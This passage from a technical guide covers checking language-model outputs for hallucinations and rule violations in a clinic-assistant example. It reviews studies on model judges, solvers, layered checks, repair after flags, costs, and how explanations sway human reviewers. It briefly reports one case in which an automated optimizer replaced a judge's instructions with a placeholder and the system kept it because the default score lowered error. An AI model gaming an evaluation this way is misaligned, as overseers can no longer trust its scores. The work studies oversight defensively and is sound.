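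This step is necessary even when two domains have similar overall figures. Afrin and Shihab give an example in which a judge assigns half of the answers a probability of 0.25 and the other half 0.75. In one domain, those probabilities are exactly right. In the other, the low-scored answers are correct 75% of the time and the high-scored ones 25%. Half of the answers are correct in each domain, so overall accuracy doesn't show the reversal.

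Thresholds can also fail to transfer because the prevalence of hallucinations changes between domains. In *HalluScan* (2026), 93% of the answers to scientific questions contained hallucinations, compared with 2.5% for commonsense questions. Thresholds tuned for F1 where hallucinations were common had F1 scores of 0.82 to 0.85 in similar domains, but 0.06 on commonsense questions, where flagging every answer would have scored 0.05.

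Sometimes the detection ability itself doesn't transfer. Lin and colleagues tried four existing verifiers on scientific peer reviews, where a claim may depend on several parts of a long paper. None did meaningfully better than chance on whole reviews. A general model with retrieved passages and worked examples in its prompt reached 82% accuracy on single sentences. A check that works on one-page leaflets may need the same kind of retesting before the clinic uses it on a surgical manual.

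### Testing the parts and the whole

When a check gives a wrong verdict, its builder needs to know which part failed. Each part can have its own test.

| Part | Test |
|---|---|
| Splitting | compare the extracted claims and requests with a list made by hand |
| Arguments | have reviewers judge each argument without knowing the right verdict |
| Translation | have a solver compare the formulas with an expert's |
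| Rule application | give the engine correct formulas with known outcomes |

Argument quality is the hardest of these to measure. In *Measuring AI Accountability Through Argumentation Analysis*, Henselmans, Prinzhorn and Libert (2026) had nine models defend their verdicts on 200 moral dilemmas. They used a judge model to identify the type of each argument and pose the questions that type raises. For an argument from expert opinion, these might include whether the expert knows the field. Two judges then scored whether the claims were acceptable, relevant and sufficient for the conclusion.

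The two judges agreed on whether a defence had failed in 89.6% of cases, and people decided the rest. Defences failed in 18.2% of cases. If each judge had flagged that share, chance agreement would be about 70% and kappa about 0.65, which indicates weaker agreement than the raw figure suggests. The lowest scores went mostly to models that qualified their claims under questioning, and few of those models contradicted themselves. A builder who used such scores to select arguments for a clinic might therefore discard a qualified answer such as "six hours, unless you have diabetes" in favour of "six hours".

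Good arguments can also lead to the wrong answer. *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?* (2026) compared models' predictions with decisions of the European Court of Human Rights. The quality of a model's reasoning was almost no help in telling whether its prediction matched the court's decision. Similarly, an argument for the 12-hour fast can be clear, relevant and well supported by an old leaflet, but still be wrong because of one fact missing from the graph.

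Small errors also accumulate. If splitting is right for 95% of claims, translation for 90% and the choice of rules for 95%, and these errors are independent, all three are right for only about 81% of claims, even with a perfect solver. Parts that pass their own tests can also be incompatible, for instance when one translator records notice periods in hours and another in days.

A correct verdict can also come from faulty parts. Xiao and Cai found a tax program that should have counted one exemption for the taxpayer, Alice, and one for her dependent father, Bob. It counted Bob twice and left Alice out. The total was still $4,000, so the program passed. When they removed only the duplicate, the total fell to $2,000 and the tax came out wrong, so anyone testing only final answers would have mistaken the repair for the error.

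A builder can find which part of a check most limits its performance by replacing one part at a time with output prepared by hand and rerunning the full check. If correct translations raise recall from 70% to 90%, while better arguments leave it at 70%, the builder should improve translation first. The builder should then rerun the full check on replies that were not used in the repairs, since fixing one error may expose another that it had been cancelling out.

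## Combining checks in a working system

No single method suits every fault in the clinic assistant's reply. A short program can compare two numbers, but it can't determine whether the leaflet is out of date. A working system therefore needs several checks, a rule for assigning each item to a check, and a plan for what happens when a check flags something.

### Which check for which fault

A sensible starting point is to give each fault to the cheapest check that can settle it.

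| Fault | Check | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Impossible value, or a quotation missing from the source | exact test | an appointment on 31 June |
| Number that differs from the documents | exact comparison | 12 hours in the reply, six in the leaflet |
| Request for data outside the permitted list | exact look-up | national identity number |
| Conclusion that breaks a rule with several conditions | solver, with rules that staff have reviewed | an unregistered brother may move a scan |
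| Claim on which the sources conflict | argument graph, then debate if doubt remains | the leaflet gives six hours, a newer notice eight |
| Question that the rules and documents leave open | person | whether 20 hours is reasonable notice |

The claim about free parking belongs in the last row, because no document mentions parking. A receptionist could say once whether parking is free and add the answer to the leaflet.

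Even the exact tests depend on a model, which has to identify both numbers correctly as the fasting time for this scan.

### Running exact tests first

Bąba and Chudziak (2026), in *On the LLM Verification for Argument Graph Generation*, propose an order for checking argument graphs that a model has extracted from a text. They test the graph itself before anyone uses it to judge a claim.

1. A program checks every graph for missing fields, duplicate identifiers, broken links and circular support. It also confirms that each statement appears in the source text.
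2. A solver evaluates every graph that passes. It blocks a graph that it can't evaluate, and flags one whose own main claim comes out defeated or undecided.
3. A model reviewer judges what no program can, such as whether the graph reflects the meaning of the text.
4. Models debate only the cases where the system is uncertain.
5. A person decides whatever remains.

Bąba and Chudziak compared the program in step 1 with a model reviewer, Gemini 3.7 Flash. They started from 112 short texts with argument graphs drawn by people, and made 404 copies with one defect each. The reviewer examined every graph three times.

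| | Program | Model reviewer |
|---|---|---|
| Missing fields found | 100% | 96% |
| Duplicate identifiers found | 100% | 100% |
| Broken links found | 100% | 100% |
| Circular support found | 100% | 97% |
| Correct graphs it objected to | 0 of 112 | 11 of 112 |
| Graphs with differing verdicts on identical input | none | 6.2% |
| Median time | about 1 ms | 2,758 ms |

A defect counts as found in the reviewer's detection rates if the reviewer reported it in at least one of the three runs. The program's perfect scores follow from the design, because the program was written to find these defects and had accepted all the original graphs. The rate at which the reviewer objected to correct graphs is more informative. It was 11 in 112, with a 95% interval of about 6% to 17%. At that rate, most objections would be false alarms when few graphs are faulty.

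The reviewer objected to 13.8% of the correct graphs that contained exceptions, compared with 5.6% of the correct graphs without them. It sometimes treated a premise that blocks an argument as one that supports it. A clinic's rules contain many exceptions, so a reviewer could make the same mistake there. The graphs had only three to ten nodes, and larger ones may be harder for a model.

Both checks missed some faults. When a model generated its own graphs, it always followed the rules for fields with a fixed list of values. But the field for argument type accepted any text, and 24 of the 112 graphs had an invalid entry there. The program had no list to compare these entries with, and the reviewer had no criterion for judging them. Similarly, an exact test couldn't check a policy that told the assistant to "collect only relevant details", because there would be no list of relevant details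 to compare against.

Bąba and Chudziak haven't built the solver step or tested the full sequence. Their results support running exact tests first but don't show how much the later steps would add.

A layered system also needs a rule for when its checks disagree. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (Wahi, 2026) describes a system that rewrites prompts automatically, in which a rejection by a mechanical check overrides a model's approval. Each revision goes back to the mechanical checks, with at most three attempts.

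One of Wahi's failures shows why missing verdicts need care. A model that was supposed to improve a judge's instructions replaced them with a placeholder. The judge's output became unreadable, so the software recorded a default rating of 3 out of 5. This default happened to be closer to the reference ratings on average, which lowered the error from 0.96 to 0.92, so the system kept the placeholder. A clinic should treat an unreadable verdict as a flag.

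### HAIMEDA: dividing checks by type of content

*Neuro-Symbolic Verification of LLM Outputs for Data-Sensitive Domains* (Sigloch and Benzmüller, 2026) describes HAIMEDA, a system that helps an expert witness in Germany write reports on damaged medical devices. The expert has confidentiality duties and can't send case files to an outside service, so the system runs a small language model on a local computer.

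Before the model writes anything, a logic program checks that the model has enough information. To describe the damage, for example, the program requires either the device's type, serial number and category, or the device's category, a damage description and the party involved. If neither set is complete, the model doesn't write the section.

HAIMEDA then checks the generated text against the source material for content that may have been invented, and the source against the generated text for content that may have been left out. It uses pattern matching to compare dates, numbers and identifiers, so 2024-11-03 and 03.11.2024 count as the same date. For whole statements, it combines five measures of similarity, including shared words and closeness of meaning.

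Sigloch and Benzmüller ran 100 tests on each component. They used correct statements from real reports, versions with altered values or plausible invented details, and versions with important information removed.

| What is checked | Method | Invented content detected | Missing content detected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Required input | logic program | | 100% |
| Dates, numbers and identifiers | pattern matching | 83% | 90% |
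| Phrases | rules about meaning | 76% | 90% |
| Statements | similarity scores | 72% | 65% |

The most important omission is the false alarm rate. The tests included correct statements, but Sigloch and Benzmüller don't report how many of them the checks flagged. Without that figure, the 72% is hard to interpret. The tests also used injected errors, and natural ones may be harder to find.

The 83% also shows a limit of exact tests, which can compare two identifiers only if the patterns recognise both in the text. Similarity scores have a different weakness, since a plausible invention can closely resemble a true statement. "Fast for 12 hours" and "fast for six hours" differ by one word, so a system like this would have to rely on its number check to catch the difference.

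The expert produced reports 30% faster with HAIMEDA, based on three reports written with it and three without. Writing time fell by 50% and document research by 33%, but final review took twice as long. The comparison leaves out device inspections and phone calls, which the system doesn't affect. It also doesn't show whether the finished reports contained fewer errors, or how much of the time saved was due to the checks. Most of the saving could come from having a model draft the text.

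### What to do after a flag

AWS's *Integrate Automated Reasoning checks in your application* explains that the checks only report findings and leave the response to the application. When a check finds a fault, a clinic has several options for what to show the patient.

| Response | Where it fits | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| Block the item | request for forbidden data | losing permitted content in the same message |
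| Ask the model again | badly formed or incomplete reply | repeating the fault |
| Correct the item | contradiction with a documented value | turning a correct claim into an error |
| Ask the patient | missing fact about the patient | relying on a false or mistaken answer |
| Refer to staff | conflict or vague rule | delay and staff time |

AWS recommends a flow that combines some of these. The application sends a valid reply to the user, and asks the user for clarification if the translation is ambiguous or the rules don't settle the question. For other findings, it has the model rewrite the reply using the solver's feedback and then checks the new version.

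Feedback makes another attempt more likely to succeed. In *RAIL Guard*, Verma, Prasun and Kumar (2026) took 426 model outputs that scored too low on a scale covering safety, privacy, reliability and five other qualities. When asked again without feedback, the same model brought 49.1% up to the required score within three attempts. With feedback it brought up 60.3%, but 21 of the 169 outputs it failed to repair ended up worse than before. A separate model tuned for safety raised the success rate to 96.9%, but its rewrites were less useful, with average ratings falling from 4.70 to 3.65 out of 5. Verma and colleagues work for the company that makes the tool, and the tool's own scores determined which repairs counted as successful.

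Correction can also introduce errors into claims that were right. *Mitigating Hallucinations in Medical Question Answering on ESC Cardiology Guidelines* (2026) examines a system that checks and rewrites answers about European heart guidelines. In 15 of the cases classified in the paper's audit, the verifier rejected a correct claim and the rewriter turned it into an error. The final answers still contained 49 genuine errors, 17 of them introduced by corrections. The drop from 284 hallucinations in the first drafts to these 49 errors is nearly sixfold, though the paper describes the overall reduction in hallucinations as roughly tenfold.

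The best repair depends on why the claim failed. The repair prompt in *Self-Correction Can Amplify Hallucinations* (2026) instructs a model to correct a flagged claim if the source contradicts it, keep it if the source supports it, and remove it if it can't be verified. It also forbids new facts and unnecessary changes to the rest of the reply. In the clinic example, the model would change 12 hours to 6 hours and delete the sentence about parking.

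Removing an unsupported claim also has drawbacks. *Detecting and Repairing Hallucinations in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) compares deleting the claim, replacing it with a sentence from the source, and rewriting it. In one example, deletion removed a wrong date together with a correct prison sentence. In another, replacement swapped a claim about a restaurant's ambiance for a sentence about its menu. All three methods reduced the share of answers judged to contain hallucinations, but the judges disagreed about how many remained, with estimates for the rewritten answers ranging from 65.2% to 97.7%.

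### The cost of checking 1,000 answers

Suppose the clinic's assistant writes 1,000 answers, each with three claims and one request, and 5% of these 4,000 items are faulty. In one design, a model splits each answer into items, five model calls vote on every item, and staff review every flag. If the vote catches 80% of faults and wrongly flags 10% of sound items, the share of items that staff review is

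$$0.05 \times 0.8 + 0.95 \times 0.1 = 0.135$$

That comes to 540 reviews. *Jev-LiteMAS* (2026) uses the same three quantities to work out how often a cheap screen passes work to a more expensive model reviewer.

A layered design could use exact tests for all 1,000 requests and for 1,000 claims whose values appear in the leaflet. We assume the call that splits an answer also extracts these values, and the tests catch 90% of faults and wrongly flag 1% of sound items. Each flag triggers an automatic correction, which takes one call to rewrite the reply and another to split it again for retesting.

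The other 2,000 claims get two model calls each. If the two verdicts disagree, as they might for 15% of claims, three more calls complete the vote. We assume that this procedure is as accurate as a full five-call vote, that faults are equally common in both halves, and that staff review every flagged claim.

| | Vote on everything | Layered design |
|---|---|---|
| Calls to split answers | 1,000 | 1,000 |
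| Calls to judge items | 20,000 | 4,900 |
| Calls to correct and retest | 0 | 218 |
| **Total model calls** | **21,000** | **6,118** |
| **Items reviewed by staff** | **540** | **270** |
| Faults missed | 40 | 30 |
| Sound items changed automatically | 0 | 19 |

Neither total includes rewriting a reply after staff confirm a fault. The 19 mistaken changes to sound items result from correcting without review. If the clinic also sent staff the exact tests' 109 flags, the layered design would need 379 reviews.

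Staff time costs far more than the model calls. *HalluJudge* (2026), which checks comments on computer code, reports an average cost of $0.004 per check with GPT-5.1. At that price, the calls would cost $84 in the first design and about $24 in the second. *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025), a Google DeepMind fact-checking study, provides a rough guide to staff time. It found that people judged about 14 difficult items per hour. At that rate, 540 reviews would take 38 hours and 270 would take 19. At $30 an hour, that is $1,140 or $570. A nurse comparing a claim with a one-page leaflet would probably work faster than the people in the study, who searched the web.

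The exact tests therefore save more money by avoiding false alarms than by avoiding model calls. In the first design, halving the vote's false alarm rate to 5% would avoid 190 reviews and save about $400, nearly five times the cost of all the model calls.

*HALLMARK* (2026), a study of citation-checking tools, found that model calls cost about 100 times as much as rule-based tools. It concludes that model calls are worth using mainly where errors are common or a person later reviews the flags and removes false alarms.

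### What to show the reviewer

Sending doubtful items to people helps only if the system can identify items that people judge more accurately than the model does. Jain and colleagues tested this on 1,918 sentences written by Google's Gemini models. Their automatic fact-checker was right on 87.7% of them. On the 280 sentences where it was least confident, it was right 60.5% of the time, while the majority verdict of human reviewers was right 71.3% of the time. Using the human verdicts for those 280 sentences raised overall accuracy to 89.3%.

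The gain was much smaller in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani and colleagues, 2026). Sending items to people according to confidence raised accuracy from 68.9% to 69.3%, a difference that could be due to chance. The model was wrong and people were right on only 8.9% of items, and the model's confidence was little help in identifying them.

Jain and colleagues also varied what reviewers saw. On the 280 difficult sentences, individual reviewers were right 69.3% of the time without help and 73.3% when they saw search results and quoted evidence. Adding the fact-checker's reasoning and verdict made reviewers more accurate when the fact-checker was right and less accurate when it was wrong, with no clear gain overall. Showing reviewers a one-round debate between two opposing cases didn't improve accuracy either. The debate had no clear effect whether the fact-checker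 was right or wrong, so reviewers may have ignored it.

The combined system reached 91.3% when several evidence-assisted reviewers voted on each difficult sentence. But when Jain and colleagues returned to the same pool of reviewers, who by then had more practice, the evidence no longer helped. Showing the full reasoning, verdict and confidence made them less accurate.

Arguments on both sides did better in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati, 2026). People judged a model's answers to difficult science and mathematics problems, and half of the answers were wrong.

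| What people saw | Correct answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Judgements that were right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 60.4% | 54.2% | 53.8% |
| Arguments for the answer | 74.0% | 58.0% | 58.3% |
| Arguments for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% | 60.4% |
| The model's full reasoning | 75.0% | 54.0% | 60.4% |

One-sided arguments made people accept more answers, both correct and wrong, while two-sided arguments made them accept more correct answers and fewer wrong ones. Two-sided arguments raised accuracy by 6.6 points over showing the answer alone, but this could be chance, because each condition had only 25 people judging eight problems each. People who saw the model's full reasoning were as accurate overall as those who saw two-sided arguments, but they accepted more wrong answers.

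Other studies also found that explanations can increase trust without improving judgement. In *Revealing AI Reasoning Increases Trust but Crowds Out Unique Human Knowledge* (2025), people had a relevant fact that they knew the AI lacked. They agreed with the AI 77.3% of the time when they saw none of its reasoning and 81.3% when they saw a brief version. A persuasive argument based on the leaflet could likewise lead a nurse to discount her knowledge that the leaflet is obsolete. *Critical or Compliant?* (2025) found that people's trust depended mostly on whether they agreed with the model's verdict, even when they had missed flaws in its reasoning.

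For the fasting claim, the clinic could show the nurse the sentence from the reply and the line from the leaflet, and reveal the check's verdict only after she has judged the claim herself. If she disagrees with the verdict, the arguments could help her find the source of the disagreement. Jain and colleagues cite earlier research in which requiring people to make an initial decision reduced their over-reliance on AI.

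The nurse will also manage small checks better than a complete argument graph, but more checks aren't always better. *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (Zhang, Foster and Sedoc, 2026) shows mathematically that each additional check makes a false claim less likely to pass but also gives a true claim another chance to fail. If the nurse performs each check correctly 95% of the time and a claim has to pass five, a true claim with good evidence would pass only about 77% of the time.
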